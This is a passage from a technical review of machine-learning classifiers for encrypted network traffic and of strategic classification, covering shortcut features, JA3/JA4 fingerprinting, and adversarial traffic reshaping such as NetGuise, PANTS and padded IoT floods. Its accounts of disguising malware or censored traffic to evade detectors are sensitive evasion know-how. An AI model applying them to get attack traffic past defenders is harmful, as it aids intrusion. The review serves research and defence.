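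BiasSeeker, from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, skips the model altogether and looks for fields that are suspiciously good at predicting the label. Its score is the adjusted mutual information,

AMI = (I − E) / (max(H_field, H_label) − E).

I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. H_field and H_label are the uncertainties of the field and the label, and E is the value of I expected if the labels were shuffled. Correcting for E matters because a serial number that is different for every packet determines every label, but it determines shuffled labels just as well, so I equals E and the score is zero. A field with exactly one value for each class scores 1.

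Raw sequence numbers hardly ever repeat, so they would also score close to zero unless the program first grouped them into ranges. BiasSeeker does this for numerical fields with very uneven distributions. A person then sorts the top-scoring fields into three categories:

- **Data-leakage identifiers** are addresses, ports and server names. The usual remedy is to remove them.
- **Relative artifacts** are sequence numbers, acknowledgment numbers and timestamps. Their absolute values identify a connection, but the differences between packets are informative, so BiasSeeker keeps only the differences.
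- **Task-agnostic fields**, such as the window size, checksum and time-to-live, reflect the network or the computer more than the application.

Two fields can determine the label together even when neither is informative alone, and scoring one field at a time will miss such pairs. Wang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to argue that any field a model exploits as a shortcut must share information with the label.

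Wang and colleagues applied BiasSeeker to 19 public datasets but tested the effect of hiding fields on only six, using a decision tree and a pre-trained model called NetMamba. Hiding addresses and ports always lowered accuracy, by between 0.7 and 13.5 percentage points. The largest drop was in distinguishing ten ransomware families, where NetMamba's accuracy fell from 39.1% to 25.5%. Randomising sequence and acknowledgment numbers lowered NetMamba's accuracy by 11 points on traffic from one VPN service and the decision tree's by about one. Most other changes in accuracy were smaller than four points, and some were increases. Hiding server names often raised accuracy in their results, although Wang and colleagues write that it consistently lowered it.

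These losses look small next to ET-BERT's 78-point loss. But Wang and colleagues had not split any connection between training and test data, which already made most of the relative artifacts useless to the classifiers, and they hid only one group of fields at a time.

### Ports in a standard dataset

Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, closely examined ISCX VPN-nonVPN, a 2016 dataset that is one of the most widely used in the field. They reduced each connection to its source port, destination port and protocol. On average, 87% of an application's combinations occurred in no other application, and 78% of its packets belonged to such combinations. A boosted-tree model given only the ports and the sequence number scored 93.3%. A neural network given the first 600 bytes of each packet, without addresses, scored 93.6%.

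The 87% needs careful interpretation because clients normally pick a new source port for each connection, and a combination that occurs only once is bound to be unique to one application. Such a combination helps a classifier recall a connection from its training data, but not recognise a new one.

When Cherepanov and colleagues hid the ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgment numbers from the trained network, its accuracy fell to 50.2%. A network retrained without those fields reached 91.1%. So the first network depended on those fields, even though a network could classify most of the traffic without them. It's doubtful that the second network learned anything about encrypted traffic, since Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 98.9% of the sessions in this dataset weren't encrypted.

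### What is left without the leaks

Newer datasets give better evidence of a real signal. In *ProtoTab*, Huang, Li and Yang (2026) withheld addresses, temporary ports, server names, payloads, raw sequence numbers, window sizes and several other fields, and kept training and test connections separate. Their model identified 41 websites with a macro-F1 of 89.3% using the remaining information, such as packet lengths, flags, order and timing. The best competing model that treated the same information as a string of bytes reached 62.6%. Low scores under such restrictions can therefore come from a poor choice of model as well as from a lack of information.

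Even a model that isn't given addresses can depend on a small part of its input. One such model, from Liu and colleagues, scored 90.4% on the 120-website dataset using the first five packets of each connection. Scrambling the payloads of the last four packets lowered the score to 89.0%, but scrambling only the first packet's payload lowered it to 61.1%. The first packet can contain the server's unencrypted handshake reply.

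### A new network and an adversary

A classifier can fail because a shortcut it relied on disappears in a new network, or because an adversary alters a feature that did distinguish the traffic. The audits measure the first kind of failure and provide only indirect evidence about the second.

Sequence numbers stop being useful to a classifier as soon as it meets new connections, even without an attack. Packet length can stay stable across different networks, but a sender can change it on purpose by padding packets. Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same applications on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. The distribution of window sizes had a divergence of 2.36 between the two networks, where zero means no change. For the length of the data in each packet, the divergence was only 0.06.

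Randomising a field isn't a realistic attack either. A client can't randomise the destination address and still reach the server, but it can choose the most misleading packet length available, which may do more damage than a random one.

### JA3 and JA4

One widely deployed method uses a single feature by design. JA3, which three engineers at Salesforce published in 2017, turns the ClientHello into a fingerprint of the program that sent it. It takes the TLS version, encryption methods, extensions, and elliptic curves and their formats, in the order the client lists them, and hashes this list into a 32-character code. Programs built on the same TLS software tend to have the same code, so a defender can check a connection's code against a list of codes from known malware, even if the malware keeps changing servers. A harmless program built on the same TLS software will match too.

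The slightest change to the list produces a completely different JA3 code. In 2019 Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, reported that bots were randomising their encryption methods to escape this kind of fingerprinting. In early 2023, Chrome began to shuffle its extensions in every connection so that servers wouldn't come to rely on a fixed order. Fifteen extensions can appear in about 1.3 trillion orders, so a single browser now had a new JA3 code almost every time it connected, and defenders could no longer keep a list of its codes. Chrome's developers weren't trying to evade detection, but their change did JA3 at least as much harm as the bots did.

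FoxIO, the company of one of JA3's creators, released JA4 later in 2023. JA4 sorts the encryption methods and extensions before hashing them, so shuffling them does not change the fingerprint. It also splits the fingerprint into three parts: a readable summary that includes the TLS version and the number of methods and extensions, a hash of the methods, and a hash of the extensions and signature algorithms. If a client keeps changing its encryption methods, a defender can still match the third part.

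JA4's sorting only prevents attackers from changing the fingerprint by reordering entries. A client can still add or drop entries, or use an existing software library to copy a browser's entire ClientHello. Malware that copies the ClientHello has the same JA4 fingerprint as the browser, so a defender who blocks that fingerprint also blocks the browser's users.

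## What happens when an adversary reshapes the traffic?

Copying a browser's ClientHello disguises only that message. The rest of the connection keeps its own pattern of packet sizes, directions and timing, which many classifiers of encrypted traffic use. A sender can alter that pattern too, within limits.

### What a sender can change

Padding adds meaningless bytes to a packet, up to the largest size the network can carry, usually 1,500 bytes. A sender can't shrink a packet without leaving out data, and moving that data into another packet changes the number of packets. A sender can also delay a packet but can't send it before the application has produced it. Small packets can therefore pass for large ones and fast exchanges for slow ones, but not the reverse. For example, disguising an internet call, which uses small and frequent packets, as a video stream is easier than disguising a video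 stream as a call.

An attack on an image can raise or lower any pixel, so a perturbation budget borrowed from image research allows changes to traffic that no sender could make. Limiting the number of changed features instead can rule out changes that a sender could easily make, because one simple action changes many features together. Suppose each side of a connection sends eight packets, the client's of 200 bytes and the server's of 800. If the client pads each of its packets by 300 bytes, its mean packet size rises from 200 to 500 bytes, its total from 1,600 to 4,000, and the connection's total from 8,000 to 10,400.

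| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, average and largest client packet | 200 bytes | 500 bytes |
| Bytes from the client | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Bytes in total | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Smallest packet from either side | 200 bytes | 500 bytes |
| Average packet from both sides | 500 bytes | 650 bytes |
| Client's share of the bytes | 20% | 38% |
| Packets from each side, changes of direction | 8 each, no change | 8 each, no change |

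One padding rule changes eight features and adds 30% more traffic. It also enlarges every burst, or run of packets in one direction, that the client sends. If 16 models each used one feature and these eight were among them, the padding could turn a unanimous vote into a tie. A single delay can also change several features. Holding back one packet and everything behind it lengthens the connection, its longest gap between packets and its average gap. If the other side is waiting for that packet, the gaps between its own packets grow too.

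A long list of traffic features may therefore contain only three separate sources of information: size, timing and direction. An adversary can control size by padding packets and timing by delaying them. Neither method changes a packet's direction, but a sender who can add dummy packets can also alter the sequence of directions.

### Feature values that match no traffic

Because traffic features depend on one another, an attack that changes them separately can produce a combination that no connection could have. *AdIoTack*, by Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili, gives an example in which a search for ways past a classifier might call for at least ten packets of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, with a total of at most 100 bytes. An Ethernet packet is at least 64 bytes, so ten of them take at least 640.

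Elizalde, AlSabeh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Encrypted DGA and DNS Tunneling Detection*, measured how often an attack breaks such rules. Their detector was a small neural network that looked for malware hiding in encrypted DNS traffic, using 16 features of the first 16 packets. Any real set of 16 packets has to obey these rules, among others:

- packets from the client + packets from the server = 16
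- total bytes = 16 × average packet size
- smallest size ≤ average size ≤ largest size
- changes of direction ≤ 2 × the number of packets from the quieter side

The last rule holds because each packet from the side that sends fewer packets can cause at most two changes of direction, one before it and one after.

Elizalde and colleagues used PGD, a gradient-based attack, to change the features directly while keeping each one within its usual range. They also tried attacking through a second network that had learned to compress and rebuild real traffic records, so the altered records tended to be more realistic.

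| Malware disguised as | Attack | Success | Rules broken, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encrypted DNS | Direct | 92.3% | 5.01 |
| Ordinary encrypted DNS | Through the second network | 52.5% | 3.43 |
| Other harmless traffic, such as web browsing | Direct | 99.9% | 5.07 |
| Other harmless traffic, such as web browsing | Through the second network | 20.7% | 3.72 |

None of the altered records obeyed all the rules. The rule they broke most often was that the packets must add up to 16. The success rates therefore measure how sensitive the network is to its inputs, not how often malware could get past it. The detector may still be easy to evade, since there could be valid records close to the invalid ones. The count of broken rules also doesn't measure how badly a record breaks them, so some records might need only slight correction.

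Even if a combination of feature values can exist, an attacker may not be able to produce it. Pashamokhtari and colleagues tested their attack on a real network of household devices, where the attacker could add packets but not remove any. One smart camera had already sent more packets of a certain type than any of the disguises allowed, so the attacker couldn't use that camera.

### NetGuise

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) avoids impossible records by altering the packets and then calculating the features from them. The adversary is trying to get around censorship, and the defender is the censor. The censor sees the size, direction and timing of each packet. It classifies a connection from at most its first 30 packets, because waiting longer delays the decision and takes more memory for every connection.

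The user wants a blocked application to pass as a particular allowed one. Software on the user's computer and a cooperating relay beyond the censor each pad and delay the packets they send, so the traffic can change in both directions. They can't split, drop, add or reorder packets, and they have to stay within two limits:

total padding ≤ 30% of the original bytes

total delay ≤ 50% of the original duration

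The attacker has no access to the censor's classifier and can't send it test connections, so NetGuise trains on a substitute classifier built from separately collected traffic.

Wu and colleagues used three datasets: VPN connections carrying five kinds of traffic, mobile apps, and four video services. They tested a naive Bayes model that used sequences of packet lengths and directions, an SVM that used summary statistics, and two neural networks that processed the packets in order. On unaltered traffic, each of the four classifiers had an average macro-F1 above 92%.

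In most of the tests, NetGuise had access to all 30 packets before altering the first. Wu and colleagues call the results an upper bound. In live traffic, many of the later packets are replies that don't exist until earlier ones have arrived. The researchers therefore also tested NetGuise packet by packet, without access to later packets or the ability to revise earlier changes.

| Share of connections | VPN | Mobile apps | Video |
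|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 packets known: passed as the chosen application | 82.0% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| All 30 packets known: given any wrong label | 90.1% | 89.7% | 92.8% |
| Packet by packet: passed as the chosen application | 33.2% | 5.6% | not tested |
| Packet by packet: given any wrong label | 56.3% | 41.9% | not tested |

The two settings aren't perfectly comparable, because the figures for known packets are averages over the four classifiers, all deciding after 30 packets, while the packet-by-packet figures are averages over decisions after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 packets. But the gap is far too large for this difference to be the main reason. Much of the attack's success comes from knowing later packets in advance, particularly on mobile networks, where the early packets vary a lot.

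In the packet-by-packet test on mobile traffic, an older method that makes changes without looking at the connection averaged 4.1%, and NetGuise was barely better. Access to the classifier didn't make up for missing packets either. On VPN traffic, a rival attack that could query the classifier at every packet averaged only 13.9%.

A user who only wants to avoid recognition may care more about the share of connections that get any wrong label. But that share overstates the user's success if some of the wrong labels belong to other blocked applications.

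An attacker with access to the classifier can do better than 82.0%. When NetGuise trained on the same classifier it was going to attack, one of the neural networks, its success rate on VPN traffic rose to 93.9%. Against a separately trained copy of that network, the rate was 79.5%. Random padding and delay within the same limits made only 3.8% of VPN connections pass as the chosen application, so a censor who tested the classifiers with random changes would have missed nearly all of the weakness.

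### Which disguises worked

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at four disguises in the VPN data. The traffic to hide was either internet calls or "C2", a category that includes tunnels and proxies. These are the results with all 30 packets known:

| Disguise | Success | Extra bytes | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 as streaming | 85.8% | 28.5% | 30.2% |
| Calls as streaming | 85.1% | 27.1% | 28.4% |
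| C2 as chat | 80.2% | 12.8% | 48.5% |
| Calls as chat | 78.5% | 14.5% | 45.2% |

NetGuise used nearly all of its padding allowance to imitate streaming because streaming packets are much larger than those in calls or C2. It relied on delay to imitate chat because chat packets are small but far apart. Chat was also harder to imitate because its sequence of packet directions matched the original traffic in only 35% to 38% of positions, compared with 62% to 68% for streaming.

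The classifiers evidently accepted disguised connections that were still quite unlike the applications they imitated. The average C2 packet had 218 bytes and the average streaming packet 685. Adding 28.5% to the C2 traffic raises its average to only about 280, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the padded sizes closely follow those of streaming. For calls to match chat, the average gap between packets would have to grow about tenfold, but NetGuise increased it by less than half. A better classifier might therefore distinguish the disguised connections from the real applications' traffic.

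The altered packets also worked outside the classifier's own software. Wu and colleagues replayed 200 disguised connections through a small software network, and 80.1% passed as the chosen application, compared with 3.2% of undisguised ones. But when the original connections already filled the test link, padding them raised demand to 124% of the link's capacity, and 1.8% of the packets were dropped.

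### What the censor can do about it

Wu and colleagues tested two ways of changing the input to the censor's classifier. The table shows averages over the four VPN disguises. NetGuise was again given its 30 packets in advance.

| What the classifier uses | Clean macro-F1 | Passed as the chosen application | Given any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, direction and timing, 30 packets | 97.2% | 82.4% | 90.2% |
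| Size, direction and timing, 50 packets | 98.8% | 43.6% | 68.7% |
| Size, direction and timing, 100 packets | 97.7% | 26.1% | 46.4% |
| Direction and timing, 30 packets | 62.1% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Direction only, 30 packets | 41.5% | 2.74% | 7.41% |

Watching 100 packets cut evasion by more than two-thirds without reducing clean accuracy. But NetGuise still changed only the first 30 packets in this test, which left the longer-window classifier 70 unaltered ones. An adaptive attacker would keep padding and delaying packets after the 30th, so the censor would gain less from the longer window. The attacker would need more padding, and the censor would have to wait longer before blocking anything.

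Removing packet sizes from the classifier's input makes padding useless, but NetGuise still succeeded 42.3% of the time using only delays. Removing sizes also lowered the classifier's clean macro-F1 by 35 points, even after retraining, so direction and timing can't replace the information in the sizes. This doesn't prove that size is a dominant feature, because Wu and colleagues didn't test the classifier on sizes alone.

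The 2.74% evasion rate for direction alone must be the classifier's ordinary error. Under the rules of the experiment, NetGuise can't alter the direction or order of any packet, so this classifier gives the same answer whether or not the traffic is disguised. A very bad classifier can also have a low evasion rate. One that labelled every connection as C2 would catch all disguised C2 traffic but would also block every other application. An attacker who could add dummy packets would be able to change the sequence of directions.

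Wu and colleagues also let both sides adapt. In each round, the censor retrained its classifier on the original data plus an equal number of disguised connections with their true labels. The attacker then trained a new version of NetGuise.

| Rounds of retraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed as the chosen application | 82.4% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 43.5% |
| Given any wrong label | 90.2% | 72.5% | 63.8% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

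The first round of retraining lowered targeted evasion by almost 20 percentage points and the fourth by only about three. Wu and colleagues expect further tightening to block more legitimate traffic, but they don't give false alarm rates for the retrained classifiers. The test also favours the attacker, who sees all 30 packets in advance. The 43.5% evasion rate is therefore not an estimate of how often live traffic would get past a censor's retrained classifier.

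Attackers don't always have traffic from the network where they will use the disguise. When Wu and colleagues trained NetGuise on video traffic and used it on mobile apps, 48.5% of connections passed as the chosen application. With training on VPN traffic, 42.1% passed. Both rates are about half the rate with matching data.

NetGuise doesn't alter the ClientHello, so a connection's JA3 and JA4 fingerprints still match the original application. Another possible defence is therefore for a censor to look for connections whose fingerprints suggest one application and whose packet sizes suggest another. Wu and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

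### Trees, forests and neural networks

It's unclear whether a random forest withstands reshaped traffic better than a single decision tree, because none of the available traffic studies attacked both. The NetGuise experiments included neither, but the type of model made little difference among those they tested. On VPN traffic with all 30 packets known, the attack's success rate ranged from 79.5% against one neural network to 83.5% against the SVM.

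*Evaluating Resilience of Encrypted Traffic Classification against Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Maarouf, Sattar and Matrawy, 2021) tested three attacks on a single decision tree, three neural networks and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training examples. All five classifiers used the same five features: the connection's duration, and the longest and average gap between packets in each direction. All were vulnerable to the three attacks.

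The classifiers' ranking depended on the data and the attack. On two datasets, the neural networks held up better on average than the tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier against two of the three attacks. Against the third, DeepFool, they did worse on one of those datasets. When the models trained separately on the other dataset's VPN and ordinary traffic, the two simpler ones held up better on average against all three attacks. Maarouf and colleagues suggest that the neural networks needed more data.

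These results are weak evidence about any of the models. DeepFool and PGD follow gradients, which trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers don't have, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers applied these attacks to those models. It also doesn't report a check that the altered features could come from real packets. With these features, an attack could make the average gap longer than the longest one, or shorten a gap that a sender can only lengthen.

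In *Darknet Traffic Classification and Adversarial Attacks*, Rust-Nguyen and Stamp (2022) attacked only their most accurate model, a random forest. The forest sorted Tor, VPN and ordinary traffic into eight types of application using 72 features, including the parts of the IP addresses. To disguise one application as another, they shifted each feature from values typical of the first to values typical of the second. They then retrained the forest with different amounts of disguised traffic.

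| Share of each application correctly classified | Audio streaming | Chat | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.7% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| Disguised | 10.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Disguised, 0.2% exposure in training | 50.3% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Disguised, 2% exposure in training | 95.8% | 92.1% | 12.0% |
| Disguised, 20% exposure in training | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

After the most retraining, the forest recognised disguised traffic better than it had recognised the original traffic. This is probably because the same fixed rule disguised both the training and test data, leaving a signature that the forest could learn. An attacker who kept changing the rule, as in the NetGuise experiments, would remove that advantage.

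Rust-Nguyen and Stamp describe their attack as a worst case because it ignores practical limits on changing traffic. It also changed each feature independently. Two of the three disguises failed to produce the intended classification. When audio streaming was disguised as file sharing, the forest mostly classified it as video streaming, and when email was disguised as internet calls, the forest mostly classified it as chat. The test shows that a forest can fail completely when most of its inputs change, but it doesn't show that a sender could make those changes.

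Elizalde and colleagues tested a forest of five trees on the records they had altered to fool the neural network. At most about 80% passed as web browsing or similar traffic, and only 30% to 35% as ordinary encrypted DNS. The forest was harder to fool than the network, but the attack wasn't designed for it, and an attacker who targeted the forest might do much better. Five trees are also very few for a forest, and the altered records came from the attack that ignored the links between features.

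Pashamokhtari and colleagues aimed their attack at tree ensembles. Their classifiers identified household devices from 16 packet and byte counts each minute, and raised an alarm if a device's traffic no longer looked typical. The attacker bounced a flood of packets off a device towards a victim, and added harmless-looking packets so that the device's traffic still seemed normal. The added packets made up about 2% of the traffic in one type of flood and 14% in another.

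One study compared a random forest with two kinds of boosted trees by counting the distinct combinations of feature ranges that would hide a flood of 1,000 packets. The forest had the fewest. Varying the number of trees from 50 to 300 made almost no difference, but deeper trees left fewer combinations. For one type of flood, the search found 37 combinations at a maximum depth of 8 checks, 4 at 14, and none at 20. Deeper trees check more features on each path, so unusual traffic has fewer ways to go undetected.

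A classifier with fewer combinations isn't necessarily safer, since an attacker needs only one that works. The search could also miss some combinations because it went through the trees in order without revising earlier choices, and searching in a different order often turned up new ones. The comparison didn't include a single tree, so it doesn't show what a forest gains over one.

On the real network, the attack's success could also depend on knowing when each one-minute measurement began. Every disguised flood from a motion sensor got through when the timing was perfect, but 23% did when it was off by 30 seconds. For a video streaming device, the timing hardly mattered.

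Pashamokhtari and colleagues then repaired the forest, relying on the fact that the attacker could only add traffic. The original trees often set a minimum count for a device but no maximum. The repair added upper limits, set at the most traffic each device had produced in training. Like a monotonic malware detector, the repaired forest prevents additions beyond those limits from making an input look harmless.

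The repaired forest detected 92% of the disguised floods that had fooled the original. When the researchers ran their search again on the repaired forest, they found no way to hide a flood of more than 600 packets. Accuracy and false alarms on normal traffic were unchanged, although the paper gives the false alarm rate as 9% in one place and 0.09% in another. The repair suits devices with simple, repetitive traffic. A laptop's normal maximum would be so high that a large flood could stay below it.

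### Training on traffic that could exist

Adversarial training on impossible traffic records may make a classifier resist attacks that nobody can carry out. Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, therefore alter traffic to fool the classifier, but only in ways that an attacker with stated abilities could. Their method, PANTS, combines the classifier's gradients with a solver that enforces rules such as those linking packet counts to byte counts.

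Jin and Apostolaki describe research classifiers as "70.33% vulnerable" to the traffic that PANTS generates. Training the classifiers with PANTS improved their robustness by 52.7% without lowering accuracy, and it also helped against attackers with abilities that the training hadn't covered. Training on realistic attacks had a similar benefit for detectors of malicious PDF files. An operator can't tell from the 52.7% improvement how many attacks still get through.

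The solver needs access to the classifier, which a defender has but an attacker may not. Wu and colleagues adapted PANTS for an attacker who has only a substitute classifier. The adapted version produced only valid traffic, and 61.6% of VPN connections passed as the chosen application, compared with 82.0% for NetGuise under the same rules. For two other attacks in the comparison, only 53% and 79% of the altered connections were valid. A classifier strengthened against one generator of valid traffic may therefore still be vulnerable to a better one, but nobody seems to have tested a PANTS-trained classifier against NetGuise.

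*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims for a guarantee instead, with a method that works for different types of model and different ways of representing traffic. The guarantee's practical value depends on whether it covers as much padding and delay as real senders can tolerate.

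## How much weight should a designer leave on a feature that can be manipulated?

Dropping a manipulable feature can make a classifier perform much worse. When Wu and colleagues removed packet sizes from a traffic classifier, its macro-F1 on clean data fell by 35 points. A designer can instead keep the feature and give it less weight, but can't work out how much less from training data alone, because people change their behaviour in response to the weight.

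### Publishing a rule and waiting for the response

Researchers call this problem strategic classification, after *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. The paper describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and alters the input if acceptance is worth more than the effort or expense of the change. Jury tries to find the classifier that works best after Contestant has responded. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move before the other chooses.

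Suppose a lender wants borrowers with a true score of at least 60, and a loan is worth enough that anyone will pay to add up to 10 points. A threshold of 60 admits everyone with a true score of at least 50. A threshold of 70 admits exactly the people the lender wants, after they have added their points. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) reports that Hardt and colleagues proved the best classifier is always a threshold when costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of a change depends on one score for the starting point and another for the destination. For costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard.

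Raising the threshold works for the lender because everyone can add the same 10 points. If some people can add 20 points and others none, a higher threshold no longer separates good borrowers from bad ones.

### Retraining and committing

A small model shows what unequal gaming ability does. Let true quality have mean 0 and variance 1. Gaming ability also has mean 0 and variance 1, and is independent of quality. It is measured relative to the average, so a negative value means that someone games less than most people. If w is the weight on the feature, the designer observes

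feature = quality + w × gaming ability,

because people game more when the feature counts for more. The designer estimates quality as w times the feature, and the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the error from giving real quality too little weight. The second term comes from gaming. Gaming grows with w, and the designer then multiplies it by w again.

Before the designer publishes a rule, nobody manipulates the feature, so it equals quality and ordinary training sets its weight w to 1. Once people respond to that rule, the error is 1.00, the same as if the designer had ignored the feature. The designer can then retrain on the data people produced under weight w, and the best-fitting new weight is 1/(1 + w²). Starting from 1, repeated retraining gives 0.50, 0.80, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, and settles at about 0.68.

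| Policy | Weight | Error if nobody games | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Train once | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrain until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Retraining overshoots because it treats the gaming in the latest data as fixed. A weight slightly below 0.68 would fit those data almost equally well and give people less reason to game. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), by the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, proves more generally that a designer who can commit to a policy should choose one that reacts less to the data than the policy at which retraining settles.

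That commitment is hard to keep, because a higher weight will always seem to fit the latest data better. When the weight is 0.59, the best fit is 0.74, which appears to cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26. After people respond to the new weight, the error is 0.37. *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik's slides on this result, gives search engines, product rankings and government aid as cases in which a designer may be able to commit. Competition pushes lenders and colleges towards the weight that fits the current data.

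The best weight is above zero, because a small weight provokes very little gaming. Raising the weight w from 0 to 0.1 lowers the error from 1.00 to 0.81, and gaming accounts for only 0.0001 of the remaining error.

Committing to a fixed weight has only slightly lower error than retraining in this example, but the advantage grows when people's gaming abilities differ more. If the variance of gaming ability is 10, retraining ends up alternating indefinitely between weights of 0.89 and 0.11, with errors of 6.2 and 0.79 respectively, while a committed weight of 0.32 gives an error of 0.57.

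The best weight also depends on what else the designer can measure. With the variance back at 1, suppose the designer adds a second feature that nobody can manipulate, equal to quality plus noise with variance 1. Ordinary training ignores this feature because the first one is perfect until people start manipulating it. The best committed weights are 0.50 on the manipulable feature and 0.25 on the other, which reduces the error to 0.19. Using both is better than using the second feature alone, which would give an error of 0.50.

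All this assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality. In spam, the people who game the filter are mostly the ones it is meant to stop, so a manipulable feature is less useful. If gaming ability is exactly the negative of quality, the best weight on the first feature alone leaves an error of 0.56.

### Phones in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight reported a test of this approach on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They published fuller results in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), which is the source of the figures below unless otherwise noted.

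Digital lenders in Kenya base loan decisions partly on how applicants use their phones, and some applicants have learned to exploit this. One con artist studied a lender's approvals for several months using 30 SIM cards, worked out its rule and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented researchers studying this problem from making loans, so their app recorded more than 1,000 aspects of phone use and paid weekly rewards based on what it inferred about a person's income, intelligence and other characteristics.

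They first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks, participants had no reason to change anything. In others, the app offered a random payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by an amount Δ costs a person ½cΔ². Someone who receives b for each extra unit will then change the behaviour by

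Δ = b/c,

so the size of the response reveals c. By these estimates, a reward of one cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts but only two extra calls. The estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, one cent per text produced 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16.1. People also differed, and those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

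The researchers then built two kinds of linear rule with at most three features each. The standard kind was an ordinary regression with an ℓ1 penalty. The robust kind minimised the error expected after people had responded. With one feature, that error is the average of

(right payment − a − b × (usual behaviour + b/c))²,

where a is a constant. Zhang and colleagues had added hardness of evasion to accuracy as a separate term, whereas this formula puts the response inside the error. For income, the two rules paid or deducted these amounts, in cents per action:

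| Behaviour | Cost of changing it (c) | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule reduced the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters and the weight on calls by only 13%.

In the final weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants learned only the target, while others also saw the exact weights and had a calculator to work out their payment. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error in the weekly payment across all the characteristics.

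| | Standard rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, weights secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, weights disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rules were 2% worse when nobody had a reason to game them and 11% better when everyone knew the weights. The 11% difference is about 2.4 standard errors if we treat the two groups as independent. The 2020 paper found a similar improvement with about a fifth as many observations, too few to rule out chance. For income alone, the improvement is still within the margin of error.

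Phone use was a weak predictor, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The results therefore support adjusting simple, weak rules to account for gaming, but they are weaker evidence about classifiers with thousands of features. The researchers' model also overestimated the error of the standard rules after disclosure, predicting $7.78 when it was actually $4.64, though its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rules was close.

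The researchers tested retraining only in a simulation, not in the experiment. The simulation had three behaviours and used settings chosen to show how badly retraining can go. Each retrained rule fitted the latest data well, but the squared error after people responded kept swinging, at first between about 1,500 and 4,200. The robust rule's error was 6.9. In the 2020 paper's simulation, which had different settings, retraining on all the data collected so far worked much better. Three rounds cut the error from 3,961 to 4.4, compared with 1.9 for the robust rule.

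Few designers can pay people for months to measure what gaming costs them. In an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) asked hypothetical questions instead. The answers implied that an extra call was 1.4 times as costly as an extra text, compared with about 14 times in the experiment. Even so, the survey-based rule for income had a predicted error of $3.64 after disclosure, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for one based on measured costs. The survey did not improve predictions of intelligence. Participants never faced the survey-based rules, so these figures are predictions from the same model that had overestimated the harm from gaming.

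### The cost to honest people

Gaming takes effort even when it doesn't mislead the designer. In the Kenyan model, a person puts b²/(2c) of effort into changing a behaviour with weight b, so the effort is proportional to the square of the weight. Lowering a weight from 1 to 0.59 cuts it by about two-thirds. With the costs in the table above, a typical participant would put in effort equivalent to 2.7 cents a week in response to the standard income rule and 0.6 cents in response to the robust one. These amounts are tiny because the rewards were small. A loan or a university place would justify far more effort.

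A designer who looks only at accuracy can miss the effort people waste on gaming the classifier. If everyone games to the same extent, the designer can subtract the shift and predict as accurately as before. Björkegren and colleagues observe that a company might accept this wasted effort if predictions stay accurate, while a public authority might not. Their method lets the designer add an extra penalty for the burden that gaming puts on people.

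In the lending example, raising the threshold to 70 makes every good borrower with a true score between 60 and 70 pay for extra points. Those who refuse to game the score, or don't know how, lose the loan. Honest people may therefore be worse off under a rule that anticipates gaming than under one that ignores it. Putting less weight on the manipulable feature reduces the advantage of gaming instead of requiring everyone to do it.

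### Keeping the weights secret

When the weights were secret, participants in Kenya were bad at guessing them. Those who tried to look like high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these changes were within the margin of error. Across all the rules, 39% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the weights were secret, compared with 75% when participants could see them.

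Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23%. The robust rules, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3% higher than the standard rules had when kept secret. This comparison is useful to designers who have to explain decisions, since European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

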